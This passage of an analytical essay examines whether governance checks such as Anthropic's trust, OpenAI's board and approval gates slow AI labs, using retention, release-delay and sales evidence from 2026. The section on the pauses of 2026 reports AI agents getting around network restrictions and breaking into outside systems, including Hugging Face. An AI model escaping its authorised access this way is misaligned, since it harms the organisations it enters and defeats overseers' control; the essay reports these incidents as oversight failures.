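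Leike left six months after the board's defeat. OpenAI's nonprofit still had the same legal powers, but the directors most willing to use them had gone. His choice of Anthropic suggests that he preferred a lab he trusted on safety, though its founders and research may have attracted him more than its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elected one of the five directors at the time.

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, giving up his unvested shares, according to NDTV. On the day the company listed in November, he joined a protest outside its headquarters to demand a ban on AI systems that improve themselves, Hindustan Times reported. Anthropic's trust evidently did not reassure him.

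Protest resignations are a poor measure of which labs treat safety best. A lab with a mission guardian recruits people who care about the mission, and they are the most likely to resign when the lab disappoints them. Such people might never have joined xAI. If no one resigns in protest from a founder-run lab, its staff could be content, or the lab could have never hired anyone who would protest.

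The resignations also complicate the argument that checks handicap a lab. OpenAI's staff nearly left in 2023 because the check was strong enough to endanger their shares, while Leike left after it had weakened. A lab that wants both kinds of employee needs overseers who act early enough to satisfy the cautious and explain their decisions well enough to keep the rest.

### Whether the check explains who stays

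Anthropic keeps its staff better than OpenAI does, but several explanations besides its trust fit the same figures. The strongest is the rise in the value of its shares. Investors valued Anthropic at around $20 billion in 2024, and it was worth about $1.3 trillion, 65 times as much, at the end of its first day of trading, according to Hindustan Times. Suppose an employee received $1 million of shares in 2024, to be earned over four years. Leaving after two years would mean giving up half of them, worth about $32 million by then if the company had issued no new shares. That is more than twenty times OpenAI's largest reported retention bonus, and the employee would lose it whether or not Anthropic had a trust.

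Axios reports that Amodei has worried about new recruits joining for the money instead of the mission. Share value explains SignalFire's earlier figures less well, because most of the rise came after the two years SignalFire measured. It also doesn't fully explain what happened at xAI. Investors valued xAI at $24 billion in May 2024 and about $230 billion in January 2026, according to press reports, and co-founders left throughout that time. Some had probably already earned most of their shares and could keep them after leaving.

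Research success and reputation may also explain Anthropic's retention. Success attracts good researchers, who produce more success, so a small early lead could grow even if governance had no effect. SignalFire credited the retention to autonomy, flexible work and a culture that welcomes unusual thinkers, and thought that engineers might like working on a product they already used. It did not mention the trust.

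A comparison of one lab before and after a change in its check would be more reliable if it included a second lab that changed nothing, to show how much departures were rising across the industry anyway:

effect of the change = (departures after − departures before) at the changed lab − (departures after − departures before) at the other lab

OpenAI in November 2023 is the best available case for testing which kind of lab researchers prefer, because the board changed within days while the products, computers and legal structure stayed much the same and the share sale soon resumed. Losing directors willing to overrule Altman should have mattered more to safety researchers than to other staff, so the two groups' departures should be counted separately. The departure rates in the table are invented.

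| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers, changed lab | 10% | 30% | +20 points |
| Safety researchers, other lab | 10% | 13% | +3 points |
| Other researchers, changed lab | 10% | 12% | +2 points |
| Other researchers, other lab | 10% | 11% | +1 point |

On these figures, weakening the check would have driven away an extra 17% of safety researchers and an extra 1% of everyone else. If departures had risen equally in both groups, the crisis or better offers from rivals would be a more likely cause than the weaker check.

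Even this test would be fragile. If the changed lab had forty safety researchers, the number leaving would rise from four to twelve, which would only just be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The same proportional increase among twenty researchers would not be. Colleagues also tend to leave together, as Sutskever and Leike did, so their departures are weaker evidence than the same number of independent decisions. A simple count would also give the loss of a junior engineer the same weight as the loss of John Jumper, who won a Nobel Prize for his work at DeepMind and left for Anthropic in June 2026.

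Changes in Anthropic's own governance would be worse tests of what researchers prefer, because they coincided with financial changes that could also affect recruitment. Its trust gained board seats as the company passed fundraising milestones, and its founders gained their extra votes on the same day that its employees gained a public market for their shares.

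## Speed: whether approval gates slow model releases

A lab with plenty of money and good researchers can still fall behind if its finished models wait too long for permission. An approval gate bars a lab from training a model further or releasing it until a named body agrees. As with any check, only the delay beyond what managers would have chosen counts as a handicap.

### The parts of a gate

An approval gate has a trigger for the review, a person or body that decides, information to decide on, a deadline, and a rule for what happens if nobody decides. Labs describe the trigger and the decision-maker in detail but often leave the deadline and the fallback rule vague.

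Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, examined OpenAI's procedure as it stood in October 2024. A Preparedness Team tested new models for dangerous abilities in fields such as cybersecurity and biology, and reported to a Safety Advisory Group. The group decided whether to send a case to OpenAI's leaders and board. The leaders chose what to do, and the board could veto their choice. But the chief executive appointed the advisory group after consulting the board, and its membership changed every year. If the group thought a risk unimportant, it could recommend doing nothing. The board therefore relied on information from people chosen by the executive it was supposed to check.

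The table compares that procedure with three others. Its last column shows what happens if the body meant to check management does nothing.

| Gate | Trigger | Who decides | Source of information | If the checking body does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's preparedness review, October 2024 | Tests for dangerous abilities | OpenAI's leaders, subject to the board's veto | Advisers appointed by the chief executive | The model comes out |
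| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | A major release | Management, but the committee can delay the release | Briefings from company leaders | The model comes out |
| Microsoft and OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board | A model above an agreed level of ability | A joint panel of the two companies | Staff of both companies | The model should wait |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, October 2024 | Tests of a markedly more capable model | The chief executive and a designated safety officer | Staff reports, with comments from experts | The model comes out |

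Only the Deployment Safety Board had to approve a release beforehand. A body with a veto burdens the lab less because it delays a release only if it acts, but it protects the public only if it learns of a problem in time.

Even a gate that requires a yes delays a release only if the review is the last thing to finish:

added delay = weeks before the review starts + length of the review − weeks of other preparation

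An approval gate delays a release only if the review ends after the lab is otherwise ready to launch. Suppose a lab needs eight weeks after training to prepare its computers, prices and documents. A six-week review that starts as soon as training ends adds no delay, but the same review adds two weeks if it starts four weeks later.

Waiting for the deciding body to meet can cost a lab more than the review itself. If a model is ready at a random time, it waits an average of six and a half weeks for a board that meets every thirteen weeks, but only half a week for a committee that meets weekly. For the hypothetical lab in the earlier example, the wait for quarterly meetings alone would cost $4.5 billion a year, more than three times the total assumed cost of its check. A board can avoid most of this delay by letting a few directors decide between meetings.

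Caputo would make the people who supply the information more independent by having the board approve their appointment, protecting them from dismissal and setting aside money for their work. He accepts that this would add friction and divert resources from useful products. Approval gates run by outsiders are very rare. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, outside evaluators at most labs can ask questions, warn or publish, but they cannot stop anything.

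### Releases that bypassed the gate

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint board to review their most capable models before release. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of the then-unreleased GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's prior approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft at first denied that the test had involved GPT-4, then confirmed it and said the board had approved the test afterwards.

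OpenAI's directors did not know that Microsoft had skipped the review. One of them heard about it from an employee in a hallway after a board meeting, according to Keach Hagey's 2025 account in the Wall Street Journal. Hagey also reports that Altman told the directors the joint board had approved three controversial additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for proof and found approval for only one.

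OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 without bringing it to the board. Toner said in a 2024 podcast that the directors learned of it on Twitter. OpenAI's staff saw it as a modest preview, built on a type of model that outside developers could already use. A gate triggered by a model's abilities would probably have let it through, because the chat format was mostly what made it a mass product. But the launch greatly affected competition between labs, which a board might have wanted to discuss.

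Former directors testified in Musk's lawsuit that Altman had misled them, Fortune reports. Musk lost, but the jury's verdict does not settle whether Altman misled the board. Still, the episodes give little support to the idea that OpenAI's first board slowed the company down, because the board could hardly delay a product it didn't know about.

### A committee that may never have said no

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, led by Zico Kolter, has had the power to delay releases since September 2024. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, saying its proceedings were confidential. There is no recorded use of the power, but the committee may have used it without disclosing it.

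Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a test for such claims. They ask for a named person who owns the decision, the date the arrangement took effect, a number that others can check, and a stop that somebody has used or tested under observation. They would rather a lab admit that it has not yet stopped anything than describe its process. They also think the number of decisions changed after a challenge, before a stop was needed, is a better sign of control than the number of stops. Kolter's committee has a named chairman and a date, but no checkable number or stop is publicly known.

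A record of no stopped releases would also be weak evidence that the gate has little effect. A committee that stops one release in seven on average would still approve twenty in a row about 5% of the time. Or managers might fix problems before the committee sees them, in which case the gate works without the committee stopping anything.

### Models that labs held back before 2026

Companies withheld models long before the present committees existed. In February 2019 OpenAI declined to publish the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared people would use it to produce convincing fake text. It released the full model about nine months later. Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI at the time (Fortune, 2026).

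Three years later, Amodei made a similar choice at his own company, Anthropic. It had a first version of Claude in 2022 but did not release it, partly to avoid setting off a race. ChatGPT came out that autumn, and Claude followed in March 2023. This delay probably hurt its developer more than any of the other early delays, since OpenAI used those months to win the public's attention. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust did not exist yet, so the company's founders accepted this disadvantage by choice.

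GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and came out in March 2023. OpenAI said it spent the months in between on testing and safety work, and the model was still the most capable on the market when it appeared. In July 2025 Altman postponed a model whose weights anyone could download, saying that OpenAI needed more time for safety tests. OpenAI could not have withdrawn the weights once people had downloaded them. It released the model about three weeks after the week he had planned.

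### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of weaknesses in software. The company limited access to around 40 organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, for defensive work. The group later grew to about 200 and included the US government, according to CNA's *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability*. On 9 June Anthropic released a public version, Claude Fable 5, which redirects hacking requests to an older model.

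The public therefore waited nine weeks, but the delay may have done Anthropic little harm. Selected customers had the model throughout, and the company's large fundraising round came in May, midway through the delay. By announcing that the model was too dangerous to sell, Anthropic also advertised how good it was. A delay without paying customers or publicity would be a harder test of a lab's restraint.

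Fortune presents the limited release as Amodei's choice. Anthropic's trustees reportedly also took part in the decision, which would make this the best-known case of the trust's influence on a product. But there is no public sign that Amodei wanted to release the model sooner, so the trustees' involvement doesn't show that they imposed the decision on him.

Accounts of the trust's formal powers also disagree. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, reports that the trust can block important decisions under terms Anthropic has not disclosed. Libnanews reports that, under the final prospectus, the trust can advise the board but does not set strategy in its place. Both could be right if the trust blocks decisions through the directors it chooses. That would be a slow way to stop a release, because replacing directors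 takes time and a model can be on sale within days.

Some people who know Anthropic expect it to choose safety without being forced to. Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader there, told DT Next's *Corporate experiment* that the company would favour safety over making money, and that this might put off some investors. The same article reports that some employees want Anthropic to train new models more slowly, so staff evidently disagree about whether management goes far enough.

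### The pauses of 2026

The pauses in the second half of 2026 interrupted training as well as releases. The Hugging Face break-in, after which Altman postponed OpenAI's listing, grew out of internal training and security tests in which agents got around network restrictions between May and July. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Whoever ran an approval gate would have been working from the wrong information for those two months.

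OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. This method trains models by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past another network filter. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

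Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its flagship GPT-6 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the tasks and systems it was authorized for. Reports attribute these decisions to OpenAI, without specifying whether Kolter's committee asked for any of them.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, later four, in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. At the end of August it said it had halted external cybersecurity tests and, for several weeks, paused training environments it considered riskier. It did so six months after it weakened its pledge to pause development. The company did not attribute the decision to its trustees.

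Meta also delayed a model in its Muse series. Zuckerberg said in September that safety and security concerns were the reason, but implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. He had an interest in showing that Meta could be careful without outside pressure. But no director could have imposed or lifted the delay against his wishes.

### Who imposed the delays

The cases fit the hypothesis that executives impose delays and boards do not.

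| Case | Length of the delay | Who apparently decided | Known part of a board or outside body |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | About nine months for the full version | OpenAI's managers | None |
| First Claude, 2022–23 | At least several months | Anthropic's founders | None; the trust did not exist |
| GPT-4, 2022–23 | About seven months | OpenAI's managers | A joint review with Microsoft |
| OpenAI's downloadable model, 2025 | About three weeks | Altman | None |
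| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Nine weeks for the public | Amodei | Trustees reportedly took part |
| OpenAI's training, August 2026 | Two weeks for some runs | OpenAI, probably its managers | None |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | October release shelved | OpenAI, probably its managers | None |
| Anthropic's training environments, 2026 | Several weeks | Anthropic, probably its managers | None |
| Meta's Muse model, 2026 | Not disclosed | Zuckerberg | None |

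A board could still have caused some of these delays in private, and the three cases marked "probably" rest on an absence of reports that a board was involved. Companies tend to announce decisions in their own name, and Kolter will not discuss his committee's decisions. A chief executive may postpone a launch because a director objected privately, then present the delay as his own idea. The table may therefore overstate how often managers act alone, though nobody knows by how much.

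Managers may also hold models back because they expect the board to object. If Amodei restricted Mythos partly to keep his trustees' confidence, the trust affected the release without issuing an order. Meta's delay suggests that a lab can hold a model back even without that expectation. A controlling founder has his own reasons to delay a dangerous model, such as the risk of lawsuits, angry customers and government intervention.

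If managers would have imposed these delays anyway, the delays are not evidence that the checks handicap labs. In that case, they also weaken the case for the checks, since they suggest that trustees and directors have so far added little caution of their own. Neither conclusion would hold if managers wanted to release a model and the board did not. The recorded cases include no such dispute, so they are not evidence of how much one would disadvantage a lab.

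### Record-setting models

A handicap could also show up in the quality of labs' models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a Capabilities Index. GPT-4 set the record in March 2023 with a score of about 126, and GPT-6 Astra had raised it to 167 by September 2026. Every model that set a record in that period came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and none came from Meta or xAI.

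The tally is evidence against a large handicap, because the two labs with a mission guardian have stayed at or near the front for years. It also shows that a founder with full control does not necessarily get the best model. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without the safety report that rivals usually publish at launch, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it for this. Google had also been late with such a report that spring, so publication speed does not clearly separate the two groups.

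But Google is founder-controlled by the definition used here, so the list of record-setters is mixed. If governance made no difference to which three of the five companies set records, OpenAI and Anthropic, the two labs with guardians, would both make the list by chance 30% of the time, because three of the ten possible groups of three include both. Counting every record separately would not make the evidence much stronger, since a lab that sets one record usually has the staff and computers to set another.

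Lab age better explains part of the pattern. OpenAI began in 2015 and Google has done AI research for much longer, while Musk founded xAI in 2023. Anthropic was young too, but its founders were experienced OpenAI researchers. The index also covers only models that Epoch can test, so an excellent unreleased model may not appear, which would make a cautious lab look slower than it is.

The index does allow a rough estimate of what a delay costs. According to Epoch, the record has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If a pause delays a lab's next model by the same amount of time, a two-week pause costs it about half a point and a nine-week pause about 2.4 points:

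points lost = 14 × weeks of delay ÷ 52

How much an approval gate sets a lab back therefore depends heavily on how close its nearest rival is. A lab that leads by three points could keep first place through either pause, but a lab that leads by one point would lose it during the longer one.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, within a week of restarting its largest run, so its August pauses did not prevent that release, though they may have delayed later models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks after disclosing its own pause, and by late October thezvi considered it clearly the best model available, at least until OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models arrived. If he is right, shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have helped a rival take the lead, but OpenAI's managers apparently made that decision themselves.

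### Fast decisions in computer companies

The argument that checks on power handicap AI labs assumes that involving more people and asking more questions slows decisions. *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (Eisenhardt, 1989) tested similar assumptions at eight American makers of small computers. In 1984 and 1985, Eisenhardt's team interviewed the chief executive and every other top manager at each company about one or two major decisions, such as whether to develop a new product or form an alliance. They asked for facts and dates and used the answers to build a timeline of each decision.

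Four companies decided quickly, in 2.8 months on average, and four slowly, in 14 months. Eisenhardt found that the fast companies gathered more information and considered more options than the slow ones, the opposite of what earlier writers had expected. Fast teams followed sales, cash and engineering schedules daily or weekly, and held an average of 2.5 regular meetings a week about operations. Slow teams had fewer such figures, and one spent about six months on a forecast of technical trends. Up-to-date facts, rather than long forecasts, seemed to speed decisions.

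Fast teams usually compared three or four options at once. When the company Eisenhardt calls Zap needed money, it negotiated with several possible partners while also preparing to borrow or list its shares. When its first choice withdrew, Zap quickly made a deal with the second, and the whole decision took three months. Presidential, a slow company, spent nine months on one product plan, and when that collapsed it needed five more months to find another.

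Eisenhardt found no pattern linking speed to the chief executive's power, since some autocrats decided quickly and others slowly. At Alpha, the chief executive worked alone on one product idea for most of a year, and when he presented it, the whole team opposed it. All four fast companies had at least one experienced adviser whom the chief executive consulted closely. The teams at these companies tried to agree, and if they could not, the chief executive and the manager most concerned decided.

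These results do not show that a board's veto causes little delay. The companies had between 50 and 500 employees, and managers who worked together every week made the decisions. An outside director with little knowledge of the business might be much slower. Eisenhardt also derived her conclusions from the same eight cases that she used to illustrate them. She cites research on British organisations in which resistance from influential people was a leading cause of delay, and a trustee's objection to a release is resistance of this kind.

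Her findings are more useful as advice on how to run a gate. A lab can send test results to the deciding body during training, which shortens the review once the model is finished. Managers can also prepare several ways of releasing a model before they ask for approval. Anthropic released Mythos in two such ways, first to selected organisations and later as a public version without the hacking abilities. If a board can choose only between a full release and an open-ended delay, it will find it harder to refuse, and a refusal will do the lab more harm.

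## Trust: whether a check can win customers and allies

A board that might delay a profitable model also gives outsiders a reason to believe the lab's promises. Some supporters of checks therefore argue that a lab with checks can be stronger than one without them, because customers, partners and governments will deal with it on better terms. For the imaginary lab with $80 billion in sales, the check paid for itself only because trust brought in extra sales.

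### Why limits on power can attract money

A credible commitment is a promise that others can rely on because whoever made it either can't break it or would lose a lot by doing so. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that companies benefit from the right to be sued, because few people would lend to a company that no court could force to repay. Oliver Williamson, in *Credible Commitments* (1983), compared such commitments to handing over hostages. A buyer who pays for part of a supplier's new factory has something to lose by cancelling its orders, so the supplier can safely build.

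Douglass North and Barry Weingast described the best-known historical case in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989). Seventeenth-century English kings often treated lenders badly. Charles I forced people to lend to him, and Charles II stopped payments on much of his debt in 1672. After the revolution of 1688, the crown needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes, and it gradually lost the power to dismiss judges at will. From 1694 it borrowed partly through the new Bank of England, which could not lend to it without Parliament's approval.

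The crown had lost power, but it could borrow far more. Its debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on its long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to about 8% by the end of the decade, and to 3% in the 1730s. On a debt of £17 million, the drop from 14% to 8% would save about £1 million a year, roughly the crown's entire debt in 1688.

Later historians doubt that the limits on the crown are the whole explanation. Gregory Clark (1996) found that returns on English land and private loans barely changed around 1688, which suggests that property was already fairly secure. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh (2006) found that British borrowing costs stayed high and volatile for decades and moved mainly with wars. David Stasavage, in *Public Debt and the Birth of the Democratic State* (2003), found that the crown borrowed more cheaply when the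 Whigs, the party closest to its lenders, were in control. If he is right, lenders trusted Parliament because people who shared their interests ran it.

Stasavage's finding is a problem for the idea that checks on power win AI labs trust. Anthropic's trustees and the OpenAI Foundation's directors are supposed to protect humanity, and a customer cannot assume that this covers its own data or budget. A customer may also never learn that a lab skipped a safety test, whereas lenders could see every year whether their interest had arrived.

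### Who would pay for a lab's promises

Different groups want different promises, and most of them already have some other protection.

| Who | Promise they might want | What they could offer | Other protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business customers | The lab will keep their data private and limit what its agents can do | Orders | Contracts |
| Regulators | The lab has run its safety tests and reports them honestly | Lighter supervision | Legal powers, where a law exists |
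| Insurers | The lab will stop using a model that causes losses | Cheaper cover | Conditions in the policy |
| Cloud and chip companies | The lab will keep buying | Chips, money and access to their customers | Contracts |
| Researchers | Safety work will keep its staff and computers | Their labour | They can leave |
| Rival labs | The lab will slow down if they do | The same restraint | Very little |

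Customers and suppliers can offer the most money, but they have the least need for a mission guardian because contracts already protect them. If a lab trains its models on a bank's private data after promising not to, the bank can sue for breach of contract. Anthropic's suppliers have an even stronger guarantee, since the company has signed cloud agreements worth about $450 billion over seven to ten years and cannot cancel most of them, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. These agreements are what Williamson calls a hostage, and the trustees add little to the protection they give suppliers.

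No contract covers a promise to hold back a dangerous model, and members of the public cannot sue Anthropic for neglecting its public purpose. People outside the lab therefore need a guardian most, but they don't pay the lab for having one. Regulators and rival labs could offer something valuable in return, but there is no known case of a regulator supervising a lab more lightly, or an insurer charging it less, because of who appoints its directors.

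### Three conditions for a believable check

A check can work as a signal only if outsiders can see its terms and insiders can't undo it. Outsiders learn little from a promise with secret exceptions. The checking body should also have used its power against the company's interests, because if it has always agreed with management, outsiders can't tell whether it would ever disagree.

| Condition | Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI Foundation |
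|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can see the terms | Partly, and much better since October 2026 | Mostly, though its safety committee's decisions are confidential |
| Insiders cannot undo it | Doubtful, because founders and employees can reportedly overrule it together | Largely, because two attorneys general supervise the arrangement |
| It has used its power at a cost | No public case | Once, in November 2023, and staff reversed the decision within days |

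For years the terms of Anthropic's trust were its weakest point. AI Lab Watch, a newsletter that follows the labs' safety practices, complained that Anthropic had published neither the trust agreement nor the stockholder majorities needed to change it. Without those numbers, outsiders could not tell whether Amazon and Google, then large stockholders, could end the trust almost on their own. The newsletter concluded that the details were probably unflattering, since publishing good ones would have done Anthropic little harm. It suggested letting an auditor read the agreement and report on it.

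That inference is reasonable but not conclusive. Private companies keep most of their contracts secret, and Anthropic's investors may have insisted on secrecy. According to loops, the trust agreement was still private on 7 October 2026, as was the Voting Agreement, which could bind the trust to choose directors in certain ways. The company's public charter contained no clause that let shareholders override the trust. It required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, presumably so that the trust's directors could object in time.

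Anthropic's stock market filing later that month disclosed much more, including that the trust cannot fill the seventh board seat without a committee's consent. In early October, loops had described that seat simply as one of the trust's four. The stock market listing may have weakened the trust, or the filing may have revealed a limit that was already in the private agreement. Because of the earlier secrecy, outsiders can't tell which.

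The filing also shows how easily insiders could change the balance of power. *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (The Legal 500, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote seven drafts and that the first gave the founders no special share. A later draft added the 50.1% vote. If the founders cannot agree, their share votes in proportion to how everyone else votes, which is a concession to public shareholders but gives the trustees nothing. Employees' votes could also help the founders overrule the trust. thezvi reports that employees' special votes depend almost entirely on pledges to give shares to charity, so most of these employees have made such pledges. They may care more about the mission than ordinary investors do, but they are still insiders.

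Cases in which Anthropic's trust has hurt the company are hard to find. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, notes that Anthropic announced on 14 April 2026 that directors chosen by the trust made up a majority of the board. One of them resigned in May, ending the majority after less than seven weeks, and the trust had still not replaced him in early October. The trustees may have struggled to find a suitable candidate, or preferred to wait until the company had settled the terms of its listing.

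Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their wealth to charity, and the company has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, according to the Associated Press. Each founder's shares were worth roughly $23.5 billion at the end of the first day of trading, so a founder who gave away 80% would keep about $4.7 billion. The founders' pledge reduces their personal reward for cutting corners on safety, but a founder who wants to give away as much as possible still benefits from a higher share price. The dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude is better evidence that Anthropic will risk money to keep a promise, but management led that fight, so it is weak evidence about the trustees.

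The OpenAI Foundation is a stronger check on paper, because its agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware are public and investors have no vote that could abolish it. But a stronger check may not attract customers. The nonprofit's directors have put their judgement ahead of the company's value once, when they fired Sam Altman in November 2023. According to The Information, more than 100 OpenAI customers contacted Anthropic over the following weekend, after the firing had put the service they were buying in doubt. Customers might have reacted differently to a body that stopped one unsafe model and explained why, but no lab has a public example of that.

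### An exit clause makes one promise weaker and another stronger

A kill switch clause reassures investors but weakens the guardian's promise to everyone else. Suppose that using the clause costs shareholders an amount *k*, counting legal fees, bad publicity and the effort of organising a vote. If a decision by the trustees costs shareholders *c*, they have a reason to put up with it only while:

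c < k

*k* is therefore both the most investors can expect to lose through the trustees and the most outsiders can expect the lab to sacrifice. If *k* is $5 billion and each month of delay to a model costs $0.5 billion, the trustees can hold the model back for up to ten months before shareholders gain by removing them. Making the clause easier to use protects investors better but weakens the promise by the same amount.

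A clause that lets shareholders abolish the trust only after a long delay would be a better compromise than one that lets them do it easily. If abolition took at least six months, the trustees could stop a release for that long whatever it cost the lab, and shareholders would still have a way out. Promises that cost the lab little, such as keeping customers' data private, don't need this protection, because shareholders would have no reason to remove the trustees over them. The conflict arises mainly over the expensive promises that protect the public.

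A company's commitments to its cloud providers can also undermine its commitments to others. If Anthropic paid its $450 billion of cloud bills evenly, it would owe between $45 billion and $64 billion a year, and most of the bills would fall due even if its trustees had stopped it from selling a new model. Mint reports that Goldman Sachs doesn't expect the company to bring in more cash than it spends over a full year until 2030. The larger the bills and the longer the wait, the more a pause would cost, and the more likely *c* would be to exceed *k*.

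### Sales to businesses

More than 11,900 business customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from about 1,500 in 2025, according to Mint. By the end of October its run rate, the yearly revenue implied by recent sales, had reached $81 billion, up $10 billion in a month. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) said the company was widely seen as a safer alternative to its rivals, and put Claude's share of the market for models sold to businesses at 32%, the largest of any.

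These figures fit the trust thesis, but better products could also explain them. The Legal 500 reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Most of them had bought Claude before the trust chose a majority of the board, and the appointment of another director is unlikely to explain such a large increase. The models improved a great deal that year, especially at writing code.

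Two events in 2026 allow a rough test of whether trust affects sales. In February Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Sales should have suffered if customers had been paying for that promise, but revenue rose nearly 150%, from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second. In late July the company disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems, and growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter. Although the slowdown followed the disclosure, thezvi attributes it mainly to weaker models, and also to problems over data retention with Claude Fable. Only the data problems are about trust, and a lab can fix them with better terms for customers' data.

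Press reports describe a surge in OpenAI's business sales in autumn 2026, soon after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Buyers who put safety first would have been expected to leave. Either most buyers cared more about what Astra could do, or they thought OpenAI's rivals were no safer, since Anthropic's models had also broken into other systems.

The effect of a check may also be too small to detect in sales figures. The imaginary lab needed roughly 1% more sales to cover the cost of its check. For Anthropic, 1% of its run rate is about $0.8 billion, and its run rate grew by that much every two and a half days in October.

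The best-known surveys of why buyers choose a model come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic and so has an interest in the results. For its 2024 report *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, Menlo surveyed 600 American managers responsible for buying information technology. Among companies that had changed models, 46% cited security and safety as a reason, 44% price and 42% performance. This supports the thesis, but "security and safety" can mean protection from hackers and data leaks, which has little to do with trustees. Menlo's mid-2025 survey of about 150 technical leaders put Anthropic's market share at 32%, the same figure Observer gave. Menlo credited Claude's rise largely to its strength at writing code and found that buyers switched models more for better performance than for lower prices.

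Neither survey included questions about boards or trusts. A better survey would have buyers choose between two products with the same price and test results, after being told that one developer has a trust that can replace its directors and the other has a controlling founder. Some buyers also have practical reasons to choose Claude. Government agencies, for example, can get it through Amazon's separate cloud service for government work, according to the investment site Inter Capital.

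Distrust may cost a company more in court than in lost sales. The Straits Times reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who tried to raise such issues at its annual meetings. Zuckerberg's votes made those shareholders easy to ignore. The settlement equals about an eighth of the most Meta planned to spend on capital investment that year, so it was a large expense but didn't threaten the company. This is only one case, and a company without a controlling founder could have made the same mistake.

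### Outside evaluators and the race to the top

Anthropic has long argued that a careful lab can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices because they don't want to look worse. If this works, a check helps the public even when it wins no customers. The pledges to let outside evaluators work inside the labs are a recent example.

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down and, as a first step, promised to give independent evaluators the same access as an employee. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. At the end of the month six companies, including Meta and xAI, signed a White House accord that encourages, but does not require, labs to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

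Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was a poor way to win trust. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already ran a joint business group, and said it would pay for the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that nobody should assess a lab while doing other significant business with it.

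On 15 October Anthropic went further, giving six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, company laptops, office space and internal tools like those of its own risk staff. Their team is now the only one in the top tier of Anthropic's three-tier system for evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, still need Anthropic's approval before they publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the six are doing.

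OpenAI took a month longer. In October it dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. On 16 November it signed agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares Apollo's terms with METR's at Anthropic.

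| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Similar to that of the lab's own risk staff, except for customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems, and researchers who can explain them |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can remove information in narrow categories | OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
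| What staff tell the evaluators | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof before publishing it |

OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomed them but argued they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. The limit on what staff say is the most important difference, because a worried employee is often the first to know that something has gone wrong. Apollo is at least allowed to report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

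The idea of a race to the top therefore only partly fits what happened. A rival copied the promise at once and delivered a weaker version two months later, although no law required it to do either. But if a rival's copy were complete, Anthropic would lose whatever advantage it had gained by going first. The race can raise standards across the industry without winning the careful lab more customers.

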